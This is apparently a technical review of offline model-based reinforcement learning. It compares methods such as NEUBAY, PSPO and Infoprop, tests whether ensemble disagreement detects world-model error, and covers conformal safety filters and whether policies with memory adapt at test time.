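1. Train the ensemble on the dataset, keep 100 models and freeze them.
2. Draw one model at random and one state from the dataset, together with everything recorded in that episode up to that point.
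3. Run the policy in that model, keeping the same model for the whole rollout.
4. Stop if the task's own rules end the episode, if the episode reaches its maximum length, or if the models disagree about the current step more than they do about any step in the dataset.
5. Update the policy (the actor) and the value function (the critic) on the recorded history and its imagined continuation, with weight κ on the recorded part and 1 − κ on the imagined part.

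The actor and critic are both recurrent networks, each with its own memory. Evidence from early in an episode may matter hundreds of steps later, so Ni and colleagues use linear recurrent units, a type of network that can carry information over a whole 1,000-step episode. Because small changes in the memory's weights can add up to large changes over a long history, they train the memory much more slowly than the rest of the network.

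To keep long rollouts from diverging, they add layer normalisation to the transition models. This operation rescales a network's k internal features at every step so that, taken together as a vector, they always have length √k. The model then sets negative features to zero and multiplies the rest by a weight matrix W to predict the change in state. One step can move the predicted state by at most √k‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector. After H steps,

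‖predicted state − starting state‖ ≤ H √k ‖W‖

The bound on how far a prediction can travel grows in proportion to H. By comparison, an error of 0.01 that grew by 10% a step would reach about 400 million after 256 steps. In a test on HalfCheetah, predictions from models without layer normalisation began to grow uncontrollably after about ten steps, while predictions from models with it stayed within a realistic range. The bound limits only the distance, so a rollout can stay within it and still be wrong.

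### Uncertainty as a stopping rule

NEUBAY has no uncertainty penalty, but uncertainty still limits what the policy can train on. When the cart brakes from 4 m/s, NEUBAY's three models disagree far more than anywhere in the logs. MOReL would send the cart to HALT, for a return of −294. NEUBAY ends the rollout after that step and keeps the predicted reward of 3 plus the discounted value of the next state, 52.5 in the earlier example. The policy is not penalised for braking, but it never trains on what happens afterwards.

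Overestimation starts at the end of the rollout. Unless the task has ended, NEUBAY uses the learned value of the final state, which training may never update. Discounting makes an error in that value harmless only if the rollout is long. If a cart can reach 4 m/s within five steps and the rollout stops there, 95% of the error would remain after discounting, so the stopping rule gives little protection against a policy that goes straight to states where the model is uncertain.

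Many rollouts were long. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th-percentile rollout lasted between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest lasted between 256 and 1,000. But three-quarters of the rollouts in each task were no longer than the 75th-percentile one, so the weight of 0.076 for 256 steps describes NEUBAY's better cases.

### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on four groups of tasks: the D4RL robots, NeoRL, AntMaze and Adroit. In Adroit, a simulated arm and hand with 28 joints handles a pen, a door or a hammer. The Adroit datasets are small and come from human demonstrations or from policies that imitate them.

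| | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (a version of LEQ) |

NEUBAY had a lower average in every group, but it had the highest mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on three of them. On Walker2d medium, for example, it scored 106.4 compared with a previous best of 95.5, and on one of the pen datasets it scored 91.3 compared with 74.1. Results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points on Walker2d medium and 28.5 on Hopper random.

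The AntMaze deficit is the largest. Ni and colleagues attribute it to narrow data, hard-to-model physical contacts and rewards that come only at the goal. The lack of a penalty for disagreement does not explain it, because when they added one, the average on the four AntMaze tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero fell from 43.2 to between 3 and 12. LEQ is pessimistic in another way, giving more weight to low estimates of return, so its success is still evidence for some kind of caution.

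### What happens when rollouts stop sooner

The strongest evidence for long rollouts comes from tightening NEUBAY's stopping rule. The columns show how uncertain a step must be, compared with the recorded steps, before it ends a rollout:

| | Above all recorded steps | Above 99.9% | Above 99% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL robots | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
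| Adroit (3 tasks) | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| AntMaze (4 tasks) | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

If imagined steps were as uncertain as recorded ones, the tightest rule would end a rollout after about ten steps on average. Those steps should be the most reliable, because the rule removes the predictions on which the models disagree most. Yet scores fell to 5 or less on 16 datasets, and estimated values rose far above the returns the policies earned. If model error were the main danger, a stricter rule should have helped.

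This agrees with the experiment in the perfect simulator. Together, the two results strongly suggest that short rollouts without a penalty can fail because of overestimation alone. They don't always fail, though. MoDAP averaged 74.5 on the D4RL robots with short rollouts and no penalty, although it retrains its models while the policy learns.

Ensemble size mattered less than rollout length for NEUBAY. Its D4RL average fell from 80.1 with 100 models to 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with five. MAPLE uses much shorter rollouts, but on the Walker2d medium data it also needed more models when its rollouts lasted 20 or 40 steps instead of ten. Removing the NEUBAY agent's memory lowered the D4RL average by about four points, so most of its performance on these robots comes from how it trains the value function.

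### Putting the penalty back

Ni and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from NEUBAY's imagined rewards. They scaled it so that a weight of 1 lowers the reward by one point on a step with average disagreement.

| Penalty weight | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL robots | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |

No single weight clearly improved either average, but the penalty's effect varied widely between datasets. The right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper medium, from 24.5 to 48.2 on Hopper random, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on one of the pen datasets, with a different weight for each. Heavy penalties made results significantly worse on six of the eight low-quality datasets in the comparison.

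Using the best penalty weight on just the two Hopper datasets would raise NEUBAY's D4RL average from 80.1 to 86.4, above VIPO's 83.6. The comparison also favoured training without a penalty, because the other settings stayed at the values that had worked best without one. These results suggest that NEUBAY can do without a penalty on most of these datasets but badly needs one on a few.

On Hopper medium, the penalty almost doubled the score even with long rollouts. Of all the results, this is the hardest to explain if penalties only correct overestimation from short rollouts, because long rollouts should then have made the penalty redundant. The data come from a single policy for a one-legged robot that falls easily. A likely explanation is that many of the 100 models have errors that these narrow data cannot correct, and that the penalty keeps the policy away from where those errors occur.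 Ni and colleagues likewise suspect that the ensemble is a poor posterior when coverage is narrow.

### Which datasets favour which side

VIPO has the highest D4RL average among the pessimistic methods in the comparison. Averaged over the three robots, the scores are:

| Data | NEUBAY | VIPO |
|---|---|---|
| random | 31.9 | 32.0 |
| medium | 79.7 | 93.6 |
| medium-replay | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| medium-expert | 115.0 | 113.6 |

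Hopper medium accounts for the whole of VIPO's lead. Over the other 11 datasets, NEUBAY averages 82.5 and VIPO 81.4.

Ni and colleagues sort all 33 datasets by quality and coverage. They count NEUBAY among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets with medium quality and moderate coverage, 5 of 11 with low quality, and 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. The stronger results with moderate coverage make sense, because an ensemble trained on varied data has to extrapolate less.

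The results on low-quality data give weaker support to the slot-machine argument. If the argument holds, the agent without a penalty should do clearly better when the data contain few good actions, but NEUBAY and VIPO score about the same overall on the random data. NEUBAY leads VIPO by about 14 points on Walker2d but trails by about the same total on Hopper and HalfCheetah. Random movements may contain too little information about walking for any method to build good models, however it handles uncertainty.

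All these scores, NEUBAY's and its rivals', depend on tuning in the true environment. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset, the training speed of the memory and the weight κ on recorded data, and both affect overestimation. Slower training holds back the growth of value estimates, and Ni and colleagues describe a large κ as a softened regulariser that limits how far the policy trusts the model. A κ of 0.05, common in pessimistic methods, often gave poor results. NEUBAY therefore replaces the penalty weight with two other settings that also control how cautious training is.

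### PSPO: reweighted models and a reference policy

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, take another route to training without an uncertainty penalty. Their method, PSPO, averages over ten models but changes the models' weights throughout training. For each model T, it measures how well the current value function Q fits that model's predictions on a batch of states and actions:

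F(T) = average of [ Q(s, a) − ( r + γ E_T[ V(s′) ] ) ]²

Here V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state under the current policy, and E_T averages over the next states that T predicts. The model's weight is then

P(T) ∝ exp( −β F(T) )

With β = 1, the setting used throughout, a model whose F is larger by 2 gets about a seventh of the weight.

Lin and colleagues call this a generalised posterior. It differs from the posterior in the Bayesian argument because PSPO gives more weight to models that are consistent with the current value function, which may be wrong, whereas Bayes' rule gives more weight to models that predicted the recorded outcomes well.

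Lin and colleagues give an example in which this effect reinforces itself. Two models have equal prior probability. One predicts that an action leads to a state worth 1, and the other that it leads to a state worth −1, so the action's average value is 0. If the value function starts at 0.1, the optimistic model fits it slightly better and gains weight. This raises the value, which gives the optimistic model still more weight. The value settles at about 0.94, with 98% of the weight on the optimistic model. Starting from −0.1 with the same data leads to −0.94, so the difference comes entirely from the initial guess. Lin and colleagues prove that training converges to a single solution if the models are similar enough, but they have not established that their neural networks meet this condition.

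In the experiments, the weights on the ten models often became very uneven. The ten were equivalent to only 1.3 to 2.0 equally weighted models on three HalfCheetah datasets, and to 3.3 to 7.5 on Hopper. PSPO's policy is also static. Its rollouts can switch models between steps, so a policy with memory would have no constant environment to identify.

PSPO averaged 91.2 over 18 D4RL datasets, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, a method that combines a belief over models with pessimism. On the 12 datasets used for NEUBAY, PSPO averaged 84.0. It scored 108.5 on Hopper medium, twice NEUBAY's score without a penalty. Giving PSPO's ten models equal weights cut that score by 68%, which fits the suspicion that some models of the Hopper robot are badly wrong.

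### Is PSPO free of pessimism?

Lin and colleagues call PSPO "pessimism-free" because it never penalises model uncertainty. As evidence, they show that the returns its models predict stay above those the policy actually earns, whereas a pessimistic method would tend to predict less than it earns.

But PSPO does penalise the policy for departing from a reference policy μ, which represents the behaviour in the dataset. At each state, it subtracts α times the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. The best policy under this rule is

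π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) exp( Q(s, a) / α )

Suppose recorded drivers go fast 1% of the time, and going fast has a value of 52.5, compared with 50.5 for going slowly. With α = 1, the policy goes fast about 7% of the time. If the logs contain no fast driving, the formula gives it a probability of zero, however high its estimated value. MOPO, with a small enough penalty, would let the cart go fast even then.

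This restraint differs from a penalty for uncertainty because it depends on how rare an action is, not on whether the models agree about its outcome. It still counts as conservatism under Ni and colleagues' definition, which includes any method that penalises actions outside the dataset. PSPO also depends on it. Without the reference policy, scores fell on all 18 datasets, by 5% to 24% on most, but by 68% on Hopper random and 79% on Walker2d expert.

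## Whether ensemble disagreement shows where the model is wrong

MOReL sends a rollout to a HALT state where its models disagree, NEUBAY ends the rollout there, and adaptive methods such as MAPLE treat the differences between models as the range of possible environments. If the models all agree on a wrong prediction, none of these methods detects the error. How often this happens seems to depend on the kind of state the models predict. Most of the evidence that disagreement indicates model error comes from robots whose state is a short list of positions and speeds, while most of the evidence against this comes from models that learn from camera images.

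### Correlation with error on low-dimensional states

In an early comparison, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) tested six uncertainty measures against the true error of the models' predictions. In one test, they trained ensembles on one D4RL dataset and measured their errors on other datasets from the same robot. In a second, harder test, they trained policies in the models without a penalty, picked the five whose predicted returns were most inflated, and replayed those policies' imagined steps in the simulator to find the real next states.

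The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the true error. A value of 1 means the measure ranks the predictions perfectly from most to least accurate, and 0 means its ranking is uncorrelated with their accuracy.

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other datasets | Hopper, other datasets | HalfCheetah, inflated rollouts | Hopper, inflated rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
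| Largest gap between two models (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the models' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The best measure combines the disagreement between the models' means with the spread that each model predicts. The sixth measure, the square of this one, did about as well. On HalfCheetah, all the useful measures did worse on rollouts where a policy had exploited the model, which is where a penalty is most needed.

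Large errors came in isolated spikes, so Lu and colleagues also tested how well each measure detected them. The ensemble's standard deviation was higher on a step from the worst 1% than on an ordinary step 93% of the time. But such steps are rare, and the average precision was only 0.25, so about three in four flagged steps would be false alarms. False alarms do less harm with a penalty than with a hard threshold, because a penalty only makes the flagged steps less attractive.

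The same measure detected large errors better than it detected distance from the data. This is useful to an agent because a model can be accurate in states far from the data, and a policy doesn't need to avoid those states.

A measure can correlate with error without responding to missing data. MOPO's measure has a correlation of 0.78 in the table, yet VIPO reports that it hardly changed when the models were retrained without the relevant data. This is probably because some movements, such as a foot hitting the ground, are hard to predict however much data there is, and raise both the error and the predicted spread. Such movements could also explain part of the correlation between error and disagreement among the models' means.

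### Infoprop: one rollout, two kinds of uncertainty

In most methods, each imagined step comes from a randomly chosen model, which mixes the environment's randomness with the differences between models. Suppose a warehouse cart brakes from 4 m/s, and three models predict mean speeds of 0.8, 2.0 and 3.2 m/s, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 m/s. The predicted randomness has a variance of 0.6² = 0.36, and the disagreement adds 0.96, so the total variance is almost four times what each model predicts. Over many steps, the rollouts spread out far more than real trajectories would.

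Infoprop, which Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) introduced in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removes the extra variation. For a single number such as speed, each step works as follows:

1. Combine the models' predictions into one bell curve with mean μ and variance σ_A², giving more weight to models that predict less randomness.
2. Compute σ_E², the variance of the models' means around μ.
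3. Draw a value x from one randomly chosen model.
4. Draw the next state from a bell curve with mean μ + K(x − μ) and variance (1 − K)σ_A², where K = σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_E²).

When the models agree, K is close to 1 and the rollout keeps x almost unchanged. For fast braking, K is 0.36/1.32 = 0.27, so a draw of 3.2 m/s moves most of the way back towards the average, to 2.33 m/s. Over many draws, the next state has a variance of exactly σ_A².

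The variance in step 4 also measures how much information the disagreement has obscured. Its square root is 0.51 m/s for fast braking. For braking from 1 m/s, where the models predict 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 m/s with a spread of 0.1 m/s, it is 0.008 m/s. Infoprop converts this variance into an entropy, a measure of lost information, and applies two limits. A rollout ends if one step loses more information than 99% of recorded steps, or if the losses add up to more than 100 times the loss on a very well-predicted step. The second limit stops rollouts in which small errors accumulate even though no single step exceeds the first limit.

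On Hopper, Infoprop produced rollouts of up to 100 steps that stayed close to the real distribution of states, while an earlier method's rollouts had spread widely after 11 steps. Learning was unstable on a simulated humanoid. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute this mainly to the value functions, not the rollouts. Eisele and colleagues' safety filter, Dyna-SAuR, uses Infoprop's single-step limit to determine which actions count as certain.

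Infoprop's derivation assumes that, inside the region where the rollouts stay, the models' average is unbiased and their predicted randomness is not too low. If the models share an error, the first assumption is false and Infoprop cannot detect the error. The method also conflicts with adaptive training because it treats the models as noisy readings of one true environment and averages them, whereas MAPLE needs them to stay different so that the policy can learn to tell them apart.

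Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* that epistemic uncertainty is a good indicator of model error if the networks have enough capacity. Their strongest example is a small one-wheeled robot that used Infoprop to learn to race. After 11 minutes of driving, it clearly outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a model. Unlike an offline agent, however, the robot kept collecting data between rounds of training, and that data could correct errors that the models shared. The paper also acknowledges that models trained on images behave fundamentally differently.

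### Imagined trajectories that drift back to the familiar

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn from camera images. A network compresses the images into a latent state, a list of numbers with no fixed physical meaning, and a transition model predicts the next latent state. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement tracks error in two versions of this model.

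They trained agents on four simulated tasks, one with a cart swinging up a pole, two with a running robot and one with a hopping robot, and did five training runs for each. An ensemble of five networks predicted the next latent state. From each run, they took the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and generated ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps from each state. A decoder translated the latent states into body positions. They then replayed the same actions in the simulator and measured how far the imagined body positions were from those in the simulator.

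The physical error grew throughout the rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement, however, stayed low in rollouts from familiar states, and in those from unfamiliar states it began high but soon fell to the same low level. In plots of the latent states, imagined trajectories that began in unfamiliar places moved towards the regions where most of the training data lay and the five networks agreed, which may explain why disagreement fell. In a comparable plot for an ensemble trained on HalfCheetah's joint positions and speeds, the trajectory became unstable and disagreement stayed high.

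Suppose a cart with a camera starts to skid. A model of this kind might predict that the skid will turn into an ordinary delivery within a few steps. Every member of the ensemble can predict an ordinary delivery, so they disagree little, even though the real cart has crashed into the shelf. An ordinary delivery also earns a high reward. The Dreamer models did overestimate rewards when they predicted ahead without new images, but their predictions were accurate when each step started from a latent state updated with a real image.

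Berger and colleagues describe the plots as qualitative observations, and they estimate the physical error with an imperfect decoder. Disagreement was likely to fall somewhat anyway, because they chose the unfamiliar starting states for their unusually high disagreement. That selection does not explain why disagreement stayed low as the error grew in rollouts from both kinds of starting state.

This kind of failure would be serious for methods such as NEUBAY, which needs long rollouts to reduce overestimated values. Its stopping rule would let a rollout continue after it had drifted back to familiar states. NEUBAY's experiments use low-dimensional states, so the result does not contradict them, but it is a reason not to assume the method would work with images.

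### Errors in features and errors in the world

Disagreement correlates with prediction error in some image-based models. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, measured the rank correlation between disagreement and errors in the predicted features, which are the numbers that an image network outputs. For five predictors of a simulated running robot, the correlation was 0.68 when the actions came from a trained policy but 0.03 when they were random, so disagreement stopped being useful for the actions least like those in the training data. In two other families of models, tested over a range of familiar and unfamiliar actions, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.42.

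A model can also predict features almost correctly and still get the quantity that matters wrong. Vakalis changed the robot's actions and compared the predicted effect with the real one in three versions of a model called LeWorldModel. The predicted change in the features as a whole had nearly the right direction. But the part of that change that encodes the robot's speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large, so predicting no effect on speed would have been more accurate.

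Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, therefore measured error in physical units. They tested DINO-WM, a model that predicts the features of a pretrained image network whose weights stay fixed. The task was Push-T, in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a table. They trained three predictors on different samples of the data. They also trained a probe, a small network that converts features into the block's position.

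For predictions one step ahead under normal conditions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error in the block's position. In imagined rollouts, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15 and to between 0.1 and 0.2 by step 50. Penalties and stopping rules operate on imagined rollouts, so 0.56 overstates how much disagreement could help them. Disagreement kept rising over the 50 steps, unlike in the Dreamer models, but it no longer showed which rollouts were bad.

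### The slippery floor

The researchers then changed the simulator partway through an episode. The predictors received the last three real images and predicted one step ahead. Each figure in the table is the value for the changed episode divided by the value for the same episode without the change.

| Change | Error in the block's position | Observed prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
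| Slippery floor, so the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove of 80 pixels | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

The middle column, which compares the predicted features with those of the image that arrived, rose with every change in the table. Disagreement fell by about a quarter on the slippery floor, where an alarm that goes off in 5% of normal episodes went off in 2%. The shove figures are for the step when the shove happened. The image that arrived at that step showed the displaced block, but the three images the predictors had received did not. Two steps later, when their input did show it, disagreement was 0.74. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13, more than any physical change did.

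Ensemble disagreement fell on the slippery floor, even though the block moved almost twice as far per step there and disagreement generally rises with movement. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar movement, the drop in disagreement was larger.

They then looked for the cause. A simple classifier could often recognise the slippery floor from the same three frames of features, so the features contained that information. Next, they replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all sign of motion. This changed the prediction error by less than 3% on the slippery floor, where the block typically slides 46 pixels across the three frames. Replacing the earlier frames with ones from a different episode raised the error by 6% to 65%. The predictors therefore used what was in the earlier frames but not how the block had moved between them.

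Using the block's motion would have improved the three predictors' accuracy on the training data very little. The block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current image and the action almost determined what came next, and friction was the same in every episode. All three predictors learned to ignore the block's motion, which is the only evidence of a slippery floor, so there was no basis for their predictions to differ.

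The study covers one task and one type of model, with only three ensemble members. Each member was trained for about 5% as many steps as the published DINO-WM model and had more than twice its error on held-out data. Better-trained members would change how much they disagree and how often an alarm goes off. They seem less likely to change the cause, because the published model also ignored the block's motion and every pair of members gave the same overall result. The probe's error was large compared with some of the effects, but correcting for it raised the slippery-floor figure from 2.79 to 3.04.

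The slippery floor is also a different problem from sparse data. Ensembles disagree on inputs unlike those in training, and here the images and actions were familiar but led to different outcomes. The result shows that disagreement is a poor way to detect that the environment has changed since the data was recorded. It does not show that disagreement fails to find gaps in a dataset, which is what MOReL uses it for.

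### Estimates before acting and errors observed afterwards

Before acting, a cautious agent needs to know how reliable a prediction is. It can compute ensemble disagreement at that point, both in imagined training and in the real environment, but measuring prediction error requires the real outcome. A penalty in offline training therefore can't use the observed error of an action that nobody has tried.

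An adaptive agent can use observed errors, since it changes its behaviour in response to outcomes. In the Push-T tests, an alarm based on observed error caught 85% of the large shoves at the step they happened, while one based on disagreement caught 6%. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) reports a similar contrast for a simulated car that enters a zone where it travels 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's uncertainty score stayed flat until the car crashed. The observed error rose sharply as the car entered the zone, early enough for the paper's method to steer it away from the obstacle.

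Observing prediction errors protects an agent only if a harmless error comes before a harmful one. The car had several steps between the first sign of trouble and the obstacle. A warehouse cart that brakes from 4 m/s for the first time just before a shelf has no such interval, so it gets the observation that would correct its model only when it collides.

### When no training model contains the change

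An adaptive policy can observe an error and still not respond well. Suppose the floor is now slippery everywhere, and the cart brakes from 1 m/s. The three models predict 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51 m/s, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the cart slows only to 0.9 m/s, about four standard deviations from every prediction. Bayes' rule changes the models' probabilities from a third each to 21%, 32% and 47%, but the average prediction for the next attempt is still 0.50 m/s.

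Bayes' rule compares the models with one another, and their probabilities must sum to 1, so the least bad model gains weight even when all of them are badly wrong. An agent could detect this by also checking how improbable the outcome was under the best model, but a belief over the three models does not contain that information.

A policy with a learned memory has the same problem. If the cart brakes the same way from 1 m/s in all the training models, training does not teach the encoder to track slow braking or the policy to react to it, much as the Push-T predictors never learned to use the block's motion. The policy might still respond sensibly, as LocoFormer's did when its robots walked on stilts, but LocoFormer had trained on about 100,000 different bodies.

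### Conformal methods

Conformal methods use past errors to set a margin around new predictions. Cao and Bansal apply one to a safety filter for robots with cameras:

1. After each step, measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one computed from the new image.
2. Set a radius large enough to cover a chosen share of these errors, such as 80%.
3. Predict the result of the next proposed action, and find the lowest safety value of any latent state within that radius.
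4. If this value is below a threshold, let a backup policy act instead.

The share of errors that the radius is meant to cover changes as the robot moves. With a target of 20% misses and their step size of 0.05, each error outside the radius (a miss) lowers the permitted share of misses by 4 percentage points, and each error inside raises it by 1. The radius therefore holds steady when one error in five falls outside. After T steps, the actual share of misses is within 17/T of the target, which is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000. This bound holds even if the environment changes.

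The guarantee covers only the number of misses, so they could all fall in the moments before a crash. The researchers also cap the radius, because a very large one would include latent states that correspond to nothing real. With the cap, the guarantee holds only if new episodes resemble the recordings used to set it, and the filter's own interventions can break that assumption. The researchers state that the method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

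In hardware tests, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded throws in 480 runs and counted how many failures each filter prevented. When the arm jerked suddenly, the researchers' filter and one based on ensemble disagreement both prevented many failures. The ensemble could detect the jerk from its input because the action was unfamiliar. When the images arrived late, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the researchers' filter.

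In a simulated task where an arm had to move a globe past a vase, the disagreement-based filter had the fewest failures after the researchers altered the timing of the model or its images. However, it often stalled because it treated so many states as unfamiliar. The conformal filter had somewhat more failures but completed more tasks.

Observed error has weaknesses as a signal too. It does not distinguish a wrong model from an unpredictable environment, and it rose sharply while the tomato bounced around in the dustpan. It also includes errors in parts of the latent state that are irrelevant to safety.

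### More varied models and more varied data

Another remedy is to make the models disagree more. MoDAP retrains its models to be easier to tell apart, and Khan and Šiljak suggest using different image encoders to test whether variety helps. More varied models could help where data are scarce, because models trained the same way may extrapolate the same way. They would not have revealed the slippery floor, because predictors that ignore the block's motion have no basis for different predictions about it, however much they differ in other ways.

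A fixed dataset also limits which models the policy can train on. A model in which the cart slides when it brakes from 1 m/s contradicts the logs. MoDAP's training keeps each model close to the recorded outcomes, and Bayes' rule gives a model that contradicts them almost no probability. This is appropriate if the environment is still the one that produced the data. Training on varied models that fit the data can prepare a policy for braking at 4 m/s, where the cart's behavior is unknown, but it can't prepare the policy for a floor that has changed since the data was collected.

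Adding a measure of distance from the data does not reliably help either. Vakalis found that an equal mix of disagreement and distance ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone in the family of models where the mix was developed, but slightly worse in two other families, where the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.76 and from 0.42 to 0.39. For Dreamer-style models, Berger and colleagues doubt that a better uncertainty estimate would be enough and suggest changing how the latent states are built.

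Khan and Šiljak would next test predictors that infer the physics from recent movement, as the four-legged robot trained with rapid motor adaptation does. Training Push-T predictors on several floors would probably fix the slippery-floor case, but Khan and Šiljak expect the same failure when any other property that was constant in training changes. Logs from a single warehouse floor contain no such variation, so someone would have to record data on other floors or build a simulator and decide which properties to vary.

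## Whether policies adapt at test time, and when probing is worth its cost

A policy adapts only if its memory changes what it does. In the slot-machine experiment by Ni and colleagues, the agent clearly adapted, because it settled on an arm based on what it saw of the untested arm. The evidence for simulated robots is much weaker.

### NEUBAY with and without memory

NEUBAY's policy and value function both read the whole episode so far. Ni and colleagues also trained a version without the recurrent networks, which receives only the current state. The table compares average normalised scores:

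| | With memory | Current state only |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL robots (9) | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| Adroit (3 with non-zero scores) | 42.2 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze (4 with non-zero scores) | 43.2 | 1.3 |

The whole D4RL difference comes from one dataset, Hopper medium-replay, where removing memory lowered the score from 110.6 to 47.2. On the other 11 D4RL datasets, the version without memory averaged 78.4 and the full version 77.4. Memory helped on all seven Hopper datasets in D4RL and NeoRL, though by less than a point on two of them. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the version without memory scored higher on 11 of 14 datasets.

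Ni and colleagues suggest that the learned models of these robots differ only mildly, so the agent may often be able to tell which model it is in from a single state. The same gait might also work in nearly all the models, in which case the agent would not need to tell them apart. In AntMaze, they think the agent is much more uncertain, especially about the maze's layout, and needs memory to build up information about it.

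### Other ways memory could raise the score

LEQ, a pessimistic method whose policy has no memory, averages 67.6 on the same four AntMaze tasks. A static policy can therefore do well in these mazes, so the drop to 1.3 must be at least partly due to how NEUBAY trains.

One possible cause is the value function. NEUBAY trains in 100 models, and the value of the same action in the same state can vary widely between them. A value function that receives only the current state has to average over the models, while one that receives the history can partly distinguish them. Better value estimates could produce a better policy even if that policy behaved the same way in every environment. Ni and colleagues removed memory from the policy and the value function together, so their comparison cannot separate this effect from adaptation at test time.

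In AntMaze, the agent also does not observe the goal's location, which is chosen at random within a small region each episode. This uncertainty is unrelated to gaps in the data. An agent that remembers where it has already looked can search the region without repeating itself, even if it has a perfect model of the maze.

The two versions also received different amounts of tuning. For each D4RL dataset, Ni and colleagues chose the full version's settings from 15 combinations of five training speeds for the memory and three weights on recorded data. For the version without memory, they had only the three weights to choose from. The best of 15 noisy results tends to be higher than the best of three, even if the settings make no difference.

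Training the memory slowly also limits value overestimation. On Hopper medium-replay, where memory helped most outside AntMaze, the best setting trained the memory more than 300 times as slowly as the rest of the network. But on Walker2d medium-replay, the best setting trained it 100 times as slowly, and removing the memory raised the score from 99.3 to 112.8. Slow training is therefore unlikely to fully explain why memory helped on Hopper.

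When NEUBAY fails in a maze, it shows little sign of correcting itself. In the medium and large mazes, agents with memory often stayed near the start or ran into nearby walls. Ni and colleagues attribute this mainly to limited exploration and the difficulty of modelling long journeys with many collisions.

### What MAPLE's memory contains

The MAPLE paper examined the context vector z, the encoder's 16-number summary of the history. It took 10,000 states from the medium-replay data for Walker2d and for HalfCheetah, ran the policy for ten steps in each learned model, and plotted the average size of the numbers in z for ten of the models.

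At the first step, the curves for the ten models almost coincided. After four or five steps they had separated into several groups, so the context vector carries information about which model the policy is in. However, each curve is an average over many rollouts, so the curves can differ clearly even if the encoder often cannot identify the model from a single rollout.

In the real environment (the simulator that produced the data), by contrast, the size of z kept changing over 1,000 steps, oscillating within roughly the range it had reached in the learned models. The robot's physics did not change during the episode, so an estimate of the physics alone should have settled. MAPLE's developers suggest that the real environment resembles a combination of the learned models. Another possible explanation is that z also follows the robot's stride, which repeats throughout the episode.

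They also disturbed the encoder's memory at steps 200, 400 and 600, and each time z returned to its usual range within ten steps. They take this as a sign of stability, but it may also mean that the encoder relies on the last few steps. That is enough for a walking robot that can infer its dynamics from every stride. A warehouse cart that tests its brakes once would have to remember the result for much longer.

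The plots show that MAPLE's encoder distinguishes some training models, but not whether z changes the robot's actions in the real environment or whether those changes raise its return.

### Why standard benchmarks are a weak test

D4RL tests each policy in the same simulator that produced its dataset. Any single fully observed environment has an optimal static policy, so a policy that happens to suit that simulator can do well there without memory. A benchmark with one environment per dataset also cannot show whether the policy would behave differently in a different one.

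Tuning in the test simulator makes this worse. It lets researchers use information about the real environment, which an adaptive policy is supposed to gather itself, to pick a static policy that already suits the simulator.

The scores also reward imitation, since a policy that copies the expert half of the medium-expert data well can score around 100 without trying anything new. Finally, the tests clear the policy's memory after each episode. A fall ends the episode on Hopper and Walker2d, so anything the policy learns from a fall cannot improve its score.

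### An objective that covers several episodes

In September 2026, Ni, Jain and colleagues proposed to judge a policy by its total return over K episodes in the same environment:

J_eval(π) = E_M [ E [ Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ rₖ,ₜ ] ]

Here rₖ,ₜ is the reward at step t of episode k, and M comes from a chosen distribution of test environments. The policy keeps its memory between episodes. Discounting restarts in each episode, so the last episode counts as much as the first.

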